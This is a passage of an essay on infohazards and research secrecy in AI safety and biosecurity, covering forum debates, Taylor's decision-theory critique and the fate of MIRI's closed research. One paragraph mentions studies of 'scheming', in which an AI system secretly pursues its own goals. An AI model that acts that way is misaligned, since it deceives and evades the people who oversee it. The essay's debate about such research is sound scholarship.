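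The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and by Millidge's argument about feedback they may be bad ones, because researchers who hide their ideas never find out how often the ideas work or how soon others publish them. A LessWrong commenter who considered the concept of an infohazard valid still agreed that people can misjudge what is hazardous for a very long time without noticing. So the four tests are too strict to serve as a general rule, but the reason for wanting tests still holds.

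### Whether common knowledge makes an idea safe

MadHatter (2023) made a more radical argument against secrecy in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, posted on LessWrong that November. MadHatter claimed that nothing can be very dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works, and that a secret known to several people will eventually reach everybody, so keeping it in the meantime only gives its holders an advantage. MadHatter concluded that anyone who knew of a hazard, and suspected that somebody else did too, had a duty to broadcast it after warning the government.

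Steven Byrnes asked how this would apply to an easy recipe for new pandemic viruses that needed only widely available equipment. He imagined taking the recipe to the CDC, whose staff would say they had no quick defence and beg him not to publish. MadHatter suggested waiting 90 days, the usual disclosure period in computer security, if the agency didn't engage seriously, and perhaps much longer if it did. Byrnes saw no reason ever to publish. A software company can often fix a flaw within 90 days, but nobody can protect the world against every possible new virus in that time.

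Another user, noggin-scratcher, imagined a backpack-sized bomb, as powerful as a million tonnes of TNT, that anyone could make from household items. If everybody knew the recipe, governments could try to restrict the ingredients, but this would fail if people needed them for daily life. MadHatter conceded that such a bomb would be a counterexample if it were possible, and hoped that it wasn't. The concession leaves the general claim with little support, because common knowledge makes a technology safer only if it lets people defend themselves faster than it lets others attack.

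This reply refutes MadHatter's argument but does little to weaken Millidge's. Millidge would drop the label from a well-known idea because keeping quiet about it can no longer prevent much harm. He did not claim that such an idea is harmless. If every biologist knew a recipe for a virus, the recipe would still be dangerous, but one biologist's silence would hardly protect anyone.

The exchange about the CDC does suggest that AI safety lacked a comparable agency. A biologist with a worrying result can take it to experts at a public health agency, who can say in confidence whether the fear is justified. MadHatter did not know which US agency considered itself responsible for AI risks, and guessed the National Security Agency. Someone with a worrying idea about AI would more likely have turned to a few trusted people in the field.

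### Who makes the discoveries

Millidge doubted that a trusted group could solve the problem. He thought its members would have more requests than they could handle and were very unlikely to produce most of the insights that alignment needed. He attributed the proposal to a "great man" theory of science, in which one genius solves the whole problem. He accepted that a few researchers achieve far more than the rest, but said progress in almost every field comes from many people building on one another's work.

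Millidge pointed out that Einstein was working in a Swiss patent office when he made his early discoveries. Einstein could not have contributed if professors at a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Millidge also imagined that only people who were already experts in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, had been allowed to see later advances in machine learning. In that case, most of the people who have since advanced the field would never have entered it.

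Millidge expected alignment to need a broad understanding of how neural networks learn, a large body of software for testing and monitoring them, and regulation agreed between countries. Capabilities researchers had better mentorship and quicker feedback from experiments, and had long shared their results freely. He argued that alignment researchers would have to exchange ideas more efficiently than these rivals to overtake them, and that strict secrecy made this harder.

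One reply on LessWrong argued that a small group can produce a new framework, such as quantum mechanics, even though many people do the work of applying it. A commenter gave the example of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Several groups had been close to inventing the transistor, but the commenter saw no sign that anybody was close to Shannon's main results. A sceptic answered that few people had faced Shannon's problem before him, and that somebody else would soon have solved it.

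Commenters argued about error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Claude Shannon, published the first efficient one in 1950. It protects four bits of data against a single error by sending seven bits. A cruder scheme sends the four bits twice and adds a check bit to each copy, for ten in total. One commenter, defending Shannon, took the lack of any earlier efficient code as strong evidence that Shannon's theory had mattered. Another thought that engineers with digital computers would soon have found something nearly as good.

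Millidge's objection holds even if a few people make all the central discoveries. A closed group helps only if it includes those people, and nobody can reliably pick them in advance. For example, physicists choosing a trusted group in 1904 would not have included Einstein.

In a different reply, a commenter challenged the comparison with a scientific field. The commenter suggested that solving alignment might be more like a single engineering project, such as a compiler or a game engine, which small groups do complete, and that such a group needs only the facts useful for its project. But compiler writers draw on decades of published computer science, and alignment researchers have much less to draw on.

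The most serious objection uses Millidge's own account of science to defend secrecy. If progress depends on many people sharing ideas, keeping an idea within a small group should slow whatever others might have done with it, including dangerous work. A commenter argued that secrecy might be the only advantage a small safety community has over a much larger and richer industry. Millidge's argument shows that secrecy slows research, but not which kind of research secrecy slows more. The argument is strongest for ideas that mainly help alignment and weakest for ideas that mainly help capabilities. For the many ideas that help both, its strength depends on how much published safety work speeds up AI.

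### How much outside criticism AI safety gets

For openness to correct mistakes, people outside the group must also read the work and respond to it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that publishes a great deal but still gets limited criticism from outsiders. The article is about publication habits and does not discuss infohazards, so it is a useful check on how much of the problem secrecy can explain.

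Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments quickly. Writers can join the Alignment Forum only if existing members trust them, and working professionally on alignment is not enough. Formal peer review is slower, and Marius Hobbhahn, now the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science can also be poor, and one major machine learning conference has condemned reviewers who use ChatGPT to do their reviews for them.

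David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tended to give three reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Fear of spreading dangerous ideas was not among them. Researchers may not mention that fear to a professor who is urging them to publish, but the list suggests that habit and convenience would keep many of them away from outside critics even if nobody worried about infohazards.

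Transformer also reports a complaint that closely resembles Millidge's. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text, say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic work and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. These newcomers mostly work on an openly discussed subject, so some of the rediscovery Millidge saw may have come from not reading enough outside the community rather than from secrecy. But secrecy makes rediscovery harder to correct, because outsiders can't point to earlier work on an idea they have never seen, as these critics could after reading public posts about interpretability.

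Publication can also come too late, or reach too few independent readers, to correct a shared bias. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from about 50 years ago that claimed to have taught apes language. They worried that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous might read too much into their own results. The critics could argue this in detail because the scheming studies were public.

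Company review of papers is another barrier for employees of AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. Researchers who expected trouble in review became less willing to start certain projects. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

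## The objection that the label protects insiders

Most of Millidge's complaints are about honest error. Jessica Taylor had raised a less charitable possibility in her December 2021 essay on infohazards. She used the distinction between mistake theory, which explains bad outcomes by people's errors, and conflict theory, which explains them by clashes of interest. Taylor argued that true information rarely harms people who all want the same thing, so when a community treats infohazards as an important concept, an observer should become more confident that some people's interests clash, perhaps without anyone admitting it. Taylor had worked at MIRI, but this argument does not depend on anything that happened there.

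### Sorting Bostrom's hazards

Taylor looked at how Bostrom discussed each type of hazard in his paper and asked whether people were working against one another. She sorted 33 types into five groups:

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly adversarial | 12 | An enemy learns about a new weapon and copies it |
| Includes adversarial cases | 5 | Somebody programs a robot to launch missiles in certain circumstances |
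| Ambiguous | 2 | A vivid description stirs up an unwelcome state of mind |
| Misaligned interests | 2 | Rich people learn they will never need a social safety net and stop supporting it |
| Others | 12 | Somebody who knows how a film ends enjoys it less |

(She gave embarrassment hazards two labels, which is probably why a recount of her list gives six types with adversarial cases and eleven others.)

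Taylor admitted that counting examples was not a particularly strong argument, since Bostrom might have chosen them in a biased way. Her method has another weakness, because she often classified a hazard by the illustration that follows its definition. For example, she classified data hazards as adversarial because Bostrom goes on to discuss a malicious user, but a careless laboratory could cause an outbreak with the same data.

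Her list also omits development hazards, the type closest to the fear about AI. Bostrom included both abuse and severe accidents in this type. Abuse fits Taylor's theory well, but accidents don't, because an AI that kills everybody also kills the staff of the company that built it. The staff want to survive as much as their critics do, and the two sides disagree about how dangerous the system is.

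Commenters on the essay partly filled this gap by arguing that people with different beliefs, especially about things that are hard to test, often behave as if they had different goals. Someone who expects a machine to kill everyone has a reason to hide its design from an engineer who thinks it is safe. But if such disagreements count as conflicts, a conflict no longer implies that anyone is acting selfishly.

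### What an ideal agent gains by learning a fact

Taylor's theoretical argument starts from the standard decision theory result that an ideal agent, choosing alone, never expects to do worse by learning a fact. Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops, and a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Crop A pays 10 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. Crop B pays 6 either way.

If she doesn't know what the weather will be, crop A pays 5 on average, so she plants crop B and gets 6. If she will learn the weather before planting, she can plant A for a wet summer and B for a dry one. Her expected payoff is then

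½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8

The information is worth 2 to her. It could not be worth less than zero, because she could always ignore it and plant crop B.

The general result follows in the same way. Let *w* be a possible state of the world, *a* an action, *u(w, a)* the payoff from that action in that state, and *o* something the agent might observe. Then

max*ₐ* Σ*_w* P(*w*) *u(w, a)* ≤ Σ*ₒ* P(*o*) max*ₐ* Σ*_w* P(*w* | *o*) *u(w, a)*

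On the left, the agent picks the one action with the best average payoff. On the right, it picks the best action for each possible observation, and the formula averages the results. The agent on the right can still choose the same action every time, so it can always do at least as well as on the left.

This result holds on average, but a true fact can still mislead. Suppose the farmer learns only whether the swallows came back early, which they do before 70% of wet summers and 30% of dry ones. If they did, crop A pays 7 on average, so she plants it, and otherwise she plants B. Her expected payoff rises from 6 to 6.5, but when early swallows precede a dry summer she gets nothing, and she would have had 6 without looking at the birds.

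### Where the theorem stops

Knowledge can harm even an ideal agent because of how other people respond to it. Bostrom gives the example of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold swerves, and the blindfolded driver wins.

People can also suffer because others know they have certain information. After Stalin's wife apparently killed herself, Soviet officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and the state later tried them on supposedly unrelated charges and executed them. Taylor pointed out that in cases of political repression, the harm comes from those who want the knowledge suppressed, not from the knowledge itself.

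Taylor also looked for a case in which people with the same goal do worse because they learn something. Alice and Bob want to meet at a coffee shop but cannot contact each other. They know only Carol's, so they both go there. Then Derek advertises his shop on a billboard. If the shop seems about as good as Carol's, Alice and Bob may choose different shops and miss each other.

She wasn't satisfied with the example. If Derek's shop were clearly better, both would go there, and if it were clearly worse, both would still go to Carol's. Derek could predictably harm them only if he knew they would like the two shops about equally. Even then, his silence might reveal this, since he would have advertised otherwise.

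Bostrom's better example is about fans driving to a music festival. At a junction with vandalised signs, each driver has a two-thirds chance of remembering the right way. If the first two cars turn the same way, the third driver trusts them over his own memory, and so does everyone behind him. One time in nine, the first two are both wrong, everyone gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. In thick fog, drivers couldn't see the car in front and would have to rely on their own memories. About two-thirds would arrive, the festival would start, and the rest could follow the music.

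Nobody in this story benefits if anyone else gets lost. If the fans had agreed beforehand that the early drivers would follow their own memories, a clear view of the road would have done no harm. Alice and Bob could likewise have agreed to ignore billboards. People who share a goal and can agree on a plan never need to expect extra information to hurt them, because they can agree to ignore it. Such cases support Taylor's view that infohazards among allies are unusual, although real allies often cannot agree on a plan in time.

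Humans also fall short of the ideal agent in ordinary ways. A vivid description of a fine wine can tempt a recovering alcoholic, and researchers run double-blind experiments because knowing who received the drug could bias them. Taylor allowed for such exceptions, but she expected people to be biased towards looking for them and away from looking for hidden conflicts, since they would be the ones hiding the conflicts.

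The theorem concerns only the payoff of the person who learns the fact, so none of this shows that spreading a dangerous technology is safe. A terrorist who learns how to make smallpox can expect to do better by his own standards, but everyone else can expect to do worse.

### Withholding information for somebody's own good

Taylor was most suspicious of people who say they are withholding information to protect the person who would learn it. Cult leaders, for example, may tell followers that they are not ready for some teaching, but the followers can't judge whether this is true without knowing the teaching.

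The claim could still be true. A friend who hides a letter from a dying mother can't ask whether she would want to read it without revealing that something is wrong, and the friend may still be right to hide it. Taylor accepted that such cases could exist. But they require the mother to trust the friend completely, and she can't easily tell a kind friend from one who is hiding something for selfish reasons.

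Taylor also noticed a double standard. People who withhold information must have learned it themselves, and she had rarely, if ever, heard of one who regretted learning it. She inferred that they often thought of others as weaker than themselves. She cited Bostrom as someone who seeks out bad news, since he writes about the risk of disappointment but spends much of his time on scenarios in which everyone dies. A commenter answered that Bostrom might still be avoiding truths he would find worse.

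The double standard matters less when the information endangers third parties. A biologist can read the smallpox genome without regret and still have good reason to keep others from reading it. But during the 2022 dispute over "exfohazard", a commenter argued that people who want nobody to know dangerous information should avoid learning it too, since otherwise they may be monopolising it for selfish reasons. Researchers can follow that advice when deciding whether to ask about a colleague's secret, but not when they stumble on an idea themselves.

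Taylor's practical advice was to work out who gains and who loses from the secrecy. She quoted a poker saying that a player who can't tell who the sucker is should assume it is them. She described a large technology company that did not let its engineers read the GDPR, the European privacy law, and had lawyers read it and give them guidelines. The company could not have followed the law literally and still provided its service, and engineers who hadn't read the law could not testify that they had knowingly broken it. The rule therefore protected the company from prosecutors, though it could look like help for engineers who had no legal training.

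Soares was open about MIRI's conflict with capabilities researchers, saying he feared they would make dangerous use of its ideas. But MIRI also withheld the ideas from people who shared its aims, and Taylor's question about who loses applies to them too.

### Status, access and secret reasons

Millidge described several ways insiders could gain from the label even if nobody had planned it. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible. Since nobody else sees the idea, nobody can show that it is worthless, and Millidge thought people might even claim to have a dangerous idea when they had none. He compared this to a market in which traders can't bet against an overpriced share.

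Millidge also saw access to secrets become a mark of rank. Senior people heard more of them, and a place on a secret project showed that the organisation trusted someone. Junior staff with a worrying idea were supposed to report it to a manager, who would judge the danger. He thought this would be fine if senior people were better judges, but in his experience status usually mattered more than judgement.

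Bostrom had given a similar warning in his paper on information hazards. He noted that policies restricting information had often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that secrecy insiders "come from a culture where access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Kantrowitz was writing about national security, and thought a country that was open in peacetime would end up militarily stronger even if its rivals were secretive.

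There is some testimony that this happens in practice. In *Anonymous answers*, a series by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, biosecurity experts discussed how they handled infohazards. One said that a few people had used such concerns "to accumulate a great deal of power and influence in biosecurity". The expert liked most of these people but did not trust their undisclosed reasoning, having seen them make too many mistakes in reasoning that others could inspect. The claim is more credible because the expert was at least in mid-career and had no obvious gain from criticising colleagues. However, because the expert is anonymous, nobody can ask the people concerned for their side.

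Secret reasons can also protect a decision from criticism. If a leader says that an infohazard explains an odd choice, employees can't examine the explanation, and those who keep asking may seem reckless. Millidge worried that a cynical leader could go further and keep employees from telling each other about bad treatment, demand obedience for reasons nobody may hear, or threaten a whistleblower with dismissal. He named no organisation and described no incident, so this part of his essay shows that secrecy permits such abuse but not how often it has happened.

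Conjecture's written policy had one safeguard against such abuse. It excluded information that would only hurt the company's reputation, and an employee who wanted to report misconduct could point to that exclusion. But the company also preferred its staff not to know how many secret projects existed, which would make it harder for them to notice someone using the label to hide something else.

### How the word can end a conversation

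Suppose two researchers are discussing whether a safety team has wasted a year. One says the team has good reasons for its choices, but the reasons are infohazardous. The other can't ask for the reasons without asking for dangerous information, and would look irresponsible if they kept pressing. If the discussion stops there, the team has escaped criticism without anybody giving an argument in its defence.

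Normally, when a team says its work is going well, a critic can ask to see results. Calling the results an "infohazard" makes that request seem improper. Junior people will probably find it hardest to keep asking, because they have more to lose by seeming careless and are less likely to know whether the secret exists.

The request to delete criticism of the CDC is a documented attempt of this kind, and it failed. Pace spent a few hours writing his refusal, *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*, far longer than it takes to call something an infohazard. A busier or less certain moderator might have removed the post to be safe.

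Another LessWrong user proposed a rule that leaves less room for such a reply. In a discussion of "community hazards", topics that might upset people or damage a group, the user suggested counting anything as a hazard if a rationalist they trusted called it one. The user's example was somebody who had had a traumatic experience immigrating to the United States. The user was still generally happy for people to post about upsetting topics under a clear warning. But the rule would let trusted rationalists have a subject treated as hazardous without giving an argument, a power it would not give to anyone else.

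The vagueness of the word "infohazard" makes it easier to use the label to protect insiders. A commenter in the 2022 dispute imagined church leaders who know that a priest molested children 20 years ago. They call the fact an infohazard because it would break the congregation's heart. If somebody objects, they retreat to the milder claim that the news would be distressing and that everyone should think carefully before releasing it. Once the critic has left, they again say that the congregation must never know.

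The commenter wanted people to hear "infohazard" as "information that I want suppressed" and to expect reasons from anyone who used it. Another commenter replied that the church leaders could make the same argument with any word for information that harms a community. This is right, so banning the word would not solve the problem. Telling people that their vocabulary makes them look corrupt is not much of an answer either.

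Asking for reasons works better if the questions can be answered without revealing the secret. A researcher who says an idea is too dangerous to discuss can usually still say who might misuse it, roughly what harm would follow, and whether anyone without a stake in the matter has checked the claim. Someone with a real hazard may have to refuse to answer one of these questions, since even a hint can draw attention to an idea, but refusing to answer all three is more suspicious.

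### Newcomers in biosecurity

Biosecurity offers the best documented case of people who had to follow rules they could not learn. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a mid-2023 EA Forum post by a researcher whom commenters address as Nadia, describes the problem. Senior people disagreed about what counted as an infohazard, so newcomers got no consistent answer. Senior people also risked spreading dangerous information when they explained why it was dangerous.

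Nadia said that Open Philanthropy, a major effective altruist funder that was paying for her research, in effect controlled all efforts to build the effective altruist biosecurity community. Its staff were unusually cautious about infohazards and had little time to talk, so newcomers could not learn how the staff judged questions about infohazards, let alone criticise their judgement.

A researcher who read a draft of the post said that some junior people had fixed on a "gospel" of a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Nadia examined the proposal to stockpile high-end respirators. At $500 each, respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, not including storage. They would last about five years. To justify that expense, an advocate would need to explain in detail which pathogens the respirators were for, and people were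 reluctant to discuss that. Nadia said in the comments that she had started working on protective equipment out of deference and "might've gotten unlucky".

The organiser of a local effective altruism group reported a related problem. Biologists and engineers in the group, who might have been well suited to biosecurity, were dismissing it because they could not see why anyone considered it an existential risk, and the organiser didn't have access to the threat models either. Ideally, the organiser wanted a resource that made a good case for biosecurity without being an infohazard itself, if anyone could produce one. Otherwise, the organiser was unsure whether to encourage members to defer to the field or to accept that they would probably give it too little priority.

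Several replies suggest that infohazards were only part of the problem. A grantmaker at Effective Giving, another funder, said the organisation could share much more by overcoming obstacles unrelated to dangerous information, such as public relations, lack of time and the feelings of future donors. Another commenter said that advocates could justify most biosecurity policies by citing the risk of natural pandemics or laboratory accidents, without mentioning engineered weapons.

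Chris Bakerlee of Open Philanthropy and Tessa Alexanian wrote a guide to infohazards for reading groups and people new to the field. Nadia also wanted guidance on blogs, tweets, shared documents and conversations with language models. Alexanian replied that some people she respected would consider the guide too cautious, while others might worry that so much talk of caution would draw attention to dangerous information. She had also met people who wanted explicit rules instead of advice on how to talk to one another.

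The comparison with AI safety is limited, because Nadia used AI alignment as her example of a field with a thriving online discussion and so evidently thought the problem was less severe there. But a newcomer to AI safety may be worse off in one respect. A biosecurity researcher can at least study known pathogens and past accidents to learn what experts fear, while Conjecture's policy gave its staff five examples of dangerous information and left much of the rest to the judgement of senior people.

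### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky suggested that people call ordinary hidden information a "secret" and wanted "infohazard" to cover only facts that harm the person or group that learns them. Under that definition, most of the 12 types Taylor counted as plainly adversarial would not qualify, and the word would no longer be much evidence of conflict. Her count is fair under Bostrom's definition, which she was following. Yudkowsky's example was the idea of making antimatter by magic, which would harm all wizards if all wizards knew it. Even then, he thought ideally rational wizards could avoid the harm, and that only humans and "other such weird creatures" had infohazards in his sense.

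Another reply is that groups can withhold information sincerely. The more often honest groups talk about infohazards, the weaker such talk is as evidence of a hidden conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all groups are hiding a conflict, and that 60% of those talk a lot about infohazards. If only 20% of honest groups do the same, an observer who hears such talk should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden conflict from 50% to 75%. If 50% of honest groups do, the estimate should rise only to about 55%. AI safety is probably closer to the second case, because people who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to worry about dangerous ideas. To conclude much about a particular group, the observer would need other evidence, such as a leader who used the label mainly when criticised.

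Several experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours defended discretion. One complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and publish another that explains exactly how to misuse it. Another recalled that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. A third warned against sharing information to look clever or important. This last warning complicates Millidge's point about status, because a researcher can also gain status by revealing a dangerous idea, and disclosure, unlike secrecy, can't be reversed.

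The same interviews show how easily other motives can be mistaken for caution. One expert said people usually avoid accusing countries of having biological weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later, not because the accusation would be an infohazard. Another said governments want companies that screen synthetic DNA orders to catch dangerous ones, but don't tell them all the sequences to look for because the list itself is sensitive. Governments may have sincere reasons for this, but the secrecy still makes it harder for the companies to prevent harm.

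Even frequent misuse of the label would not show that infohazards don't exist. Governments have used national security as an excuse to hide embarrassing mistakes, but they also have weapons designs they should not publish. The church leaders' cover-up has no bearing on whether a new pathogen is dangerous. One biosecurity expert, who complained about powerful people in the field, thought excessive secrecy did more harm there than carelessness. The expert still kept other people's secrets, considering it important to be cooperative and trustworthy.

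## What came of MIRI's closed research

When MIRI closed most of its research in 2018, Jack Clark told Axios that the step would at least give other people data on the effects of secrecy, but it has given them very little. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders gave up on the closed research they had been most excited about. The nondisclosure rule stayed in place after that, and none of MIRI's leaders seems to have publicly called it a mistake.

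### Two years of slow progress

Soares was hopeful at first. In the *2018 Update* (2018), he wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon, and that some of his colleagues thought it might eventually lead to a way to attack every basic problem of alignment. While working on it, he had also accidentally solved the original version of an older MIRI puzzle about how a reasoning system could justifiably trust a successor much like itself. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI was still calling the paper forthcoming the next year.

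In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the closed work "steady and significant" but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. It gave no results or milestones that would let a reader judge this.

The review was more specific about Agent Foundations, MIRI's older mathematical programme. Its research lead, Scott Garrabrant, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 and later scored the published results. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest progress, and 3 modest progress.

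| Area | Predicted | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How a system can model a world larger than itself | 3 | 1 |
| How a system can safely hand its goals to a more capable one | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep a system's parts from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

The results fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three of five areas, but this is poor evidence that the research itself went badly. He scored only what MIRI published, and MIRI kept more of the year's work private than he had expected. MIRI then registered no predictions for 2019, because it found it hard to know what it would disclose. The policy thus deprived MIRI of a useful exercise, in which one of its researchers made forecasts that outsiders could check against the results.

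MIRI had also aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. At the time of the review it had hired three and expected to reach six to eight. In December 2019 it announced five hires, which would bring the total to eight if none of them were among the first three.

Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time between closed research and recruitment, answered questions on the EA Forum that November. He said he was speaking for himself, not for MIRI. A year earlier he had guessed that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the following year, but a questioner who checked its website found only two. Shlegeris said there had been around five, some not yet announced, so he had been wrong by a factor of two. The first reason he gave was that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he had thought.

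He could say only that the research involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing software related to them. He was not certain it was the right research to do. He described working on MIRI's approach, rather than somebody else's, as one of the two main gambles of his career.

### The end of the programme

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, quoted Soares as writing that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main effort. A year earlier, MIRI had still felt it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

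Soares did not know why the research had failed. He said MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be inherently hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly. They thought AGI might arrive before the research could influence how people built it, so it was better to stop and look for something with a real chance of success.

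This decision concerned where two people should spend their time, and it left open whether the approach could ever work. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them, some tried to rescue the old projects, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) accordingly described MIRI as "scaling back" the research rather than ending it.

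Even after the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals in the field and did not expect their next projects to resemble the popular ones.

MIRI's other programmes continued. MIRI said that most of this work was also nondisclosed by default, and that what it published was not representative of the whole. Its public work that year included Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. In Cartesian frames, Garrabrant dropped the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and treated the boundary as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

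### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 mainly looking for better plans and debating with other people working on the dangers of AI. It continued to support Agent Foundations and the directions it had begun in 2017, but on a smaller scale. Bensinger explained in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought the research was producing some results, but too slowly to matter in time.

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had changed its mind because it had less hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected in 2023. A colleague disagreed in the same post, arguing that research was still what MIRI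 did best in the medium to long term and that good technical arguments might influence regulators and AI companies more than appeals to the public would.

In December 2025, a MIRI employee answered a prospective donor's question about budgets in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, giving alignment publications as an example of what past donations had paid for. The copy of the reply on LessWrong adds "the 2020/2021 research push (that didn't pan out)". The dates are odd, because MIRI began the closed programme in 2017 and announced its failure at the end of 2020. The employee may have misremembered them, or may have meant the search for new ideas that followed. The remark doesn't address whether MIRI should have kept the research private.

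### What became of the rule

In 2020, MIRI announced that it was giving up the line of research it had kept private, but it did not relax its nondisclosure policy at that time. It has since relaxed the policy somewhat in practice, but does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. No public statement by Soares, Yudkowsky, Bensinger or Bourgon appears to express regret for adopting it.

The clearest sign that MIRI was relaxing its nondisclosure policy came in 2022, when it released a 2017 document by Yudkowsky about what a responsible AGI project would need. Bensinger said that MIRI was generally trying to share more of its thinking. It was less sure than before which technical plan would work, and he had come to believe that more candid conversations in the wider community would make success more likely. Sharing had also become easier because Soares and Yudkowsky were no longer busy with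 their own alignment research.

Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever one succeeded. This would work only if people could see one another's results. He advised people with new ideas to start by posting them on LessWrong, as John Wentworth also advised. In 2018, by contrast, Soares had expected the insights to come from a small group that did not stop to explain itself.

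But MIRI was mainly sharing its views on strategy, which it had never considered its most dangerous material. Staff had wanted to release the 2017 document for years but had repeatedly failed to produce a rewritten version they were happy with, so its release doesn't show a change of mind about secrecy. MIRI's published strategy from the same period also listed "research closure" among the things a responsible AGI project would need.

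Later remarks suggest that the rule faded without formally ending. When MIRI changed leadership in late 2023, a staff member admitted that it had not communicated its research well, partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose" and partly because communicating is hard. The employee who replied to the donor in 2025 wrote that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago" for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. They thought outsiders slightly overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for that reason, and did not say whether the rule still applied.

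The closest thing to regret came from Thomas Kwa, who was not one of MIRI's leaders. In 2023 he described his time on a small team, led by Vivek Hebbar, that had worked with Soares. The team worried less about revealing particular results than about revealing a way of thinking, because it feared that Soares's approach to research was useful for both alignment and capabilities. It feared that if it talked to other alignment researchers, the approach would spread to them and from there to OpenAI. Kwa concluded that the team had not had enough evidence to believe this and should have shared more.

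When a reader asked what the evidence had been, Kwa reconstructed the estimate with numbers that he called very rough. He now gave the approach a 15% chance of being useful for capabilities. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing anything. The chance of harm was therefore

- 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2% with careful sharing
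- 0.15 × 0.50 ≈ 8% with a lot of conversation

He had previously put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which made the two results about 7% and 23%. He had argued for secrecy because of the higher numbers and because he feared the inexperienced team was unlikely to have a big success, in which case even a modest chance of harm could outweigh the expected benefit. He also said that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance here, which is a serious problem for any rule that depends on the difference.

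Soares answered that he took seriously the possibility that some of his ideas could speed up capabilities, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked. He also said that the team had promised privacy to Hebbar, not to him, and that Hebbar could use his own judgement. Soares had tried to explain this to everyone but thought he had perhaps not succeeded. Kwa had first said that not sharing Soares's ideas was a condition of working with him, but then corrected himself, saying that Soares had demanded this in only a couple of cases. So the team may have been more secretive than Soares had asked it to be. This project came later than the one that failed in 2020, but it suggests that a rule Soares considered flexible could feel strict to people working under it.

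MIRI still thinks some AI research is too dangerous to allow. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft international agreement, centred on the United States and China. The agreement would limit the size of training runs. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, so much research would stop before anyone had a result to publish.

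Under the 2018 rule, MIRI's researchers did their work but kept it from others, whereas the treaty would ban certain research for everyone and have countries verify each other's compliance. A person could favour the treaty and still think that a small nonprofit had gained nothing by keeping its own research secret. The draft treaty is good evidence that MIRI still fears capabilities research, but little evidence of whether it would defend its old policy.

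### The expected drawbacks

The public record is enough to check whether some of the five drawbacks Soares conceded in 2018 occurred, but it seldom shows that secrecy caused them.

Recruitment fell somewhat short of MIRI's targets. MIRI also met people through its workshops for computer scientists. Of those who attended in 2018, one joined MIRI full time, four took internships and around ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Engineers with the right skills were scarce and had other well-paid options, so MIRI might have missed its targets even if its research had been open.

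The policy's effect on fundraising is harder to judge. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, from 16% fewer contributors. The number of new donors fell by 27%. The policy can't explain most of this decline, because MIRI announced it less than six weeks before the end of the year. MIRI's own explanation was that the cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 exceptional.

By late December 2020, MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The total of roughly $6.4 million was higher than in 2018, but the amount from sources other than Open Philanthropy had fallen from about $3.7 million to $2 million. Open Philanthropy's share had risen from just over a quarter to more than two-thirds.

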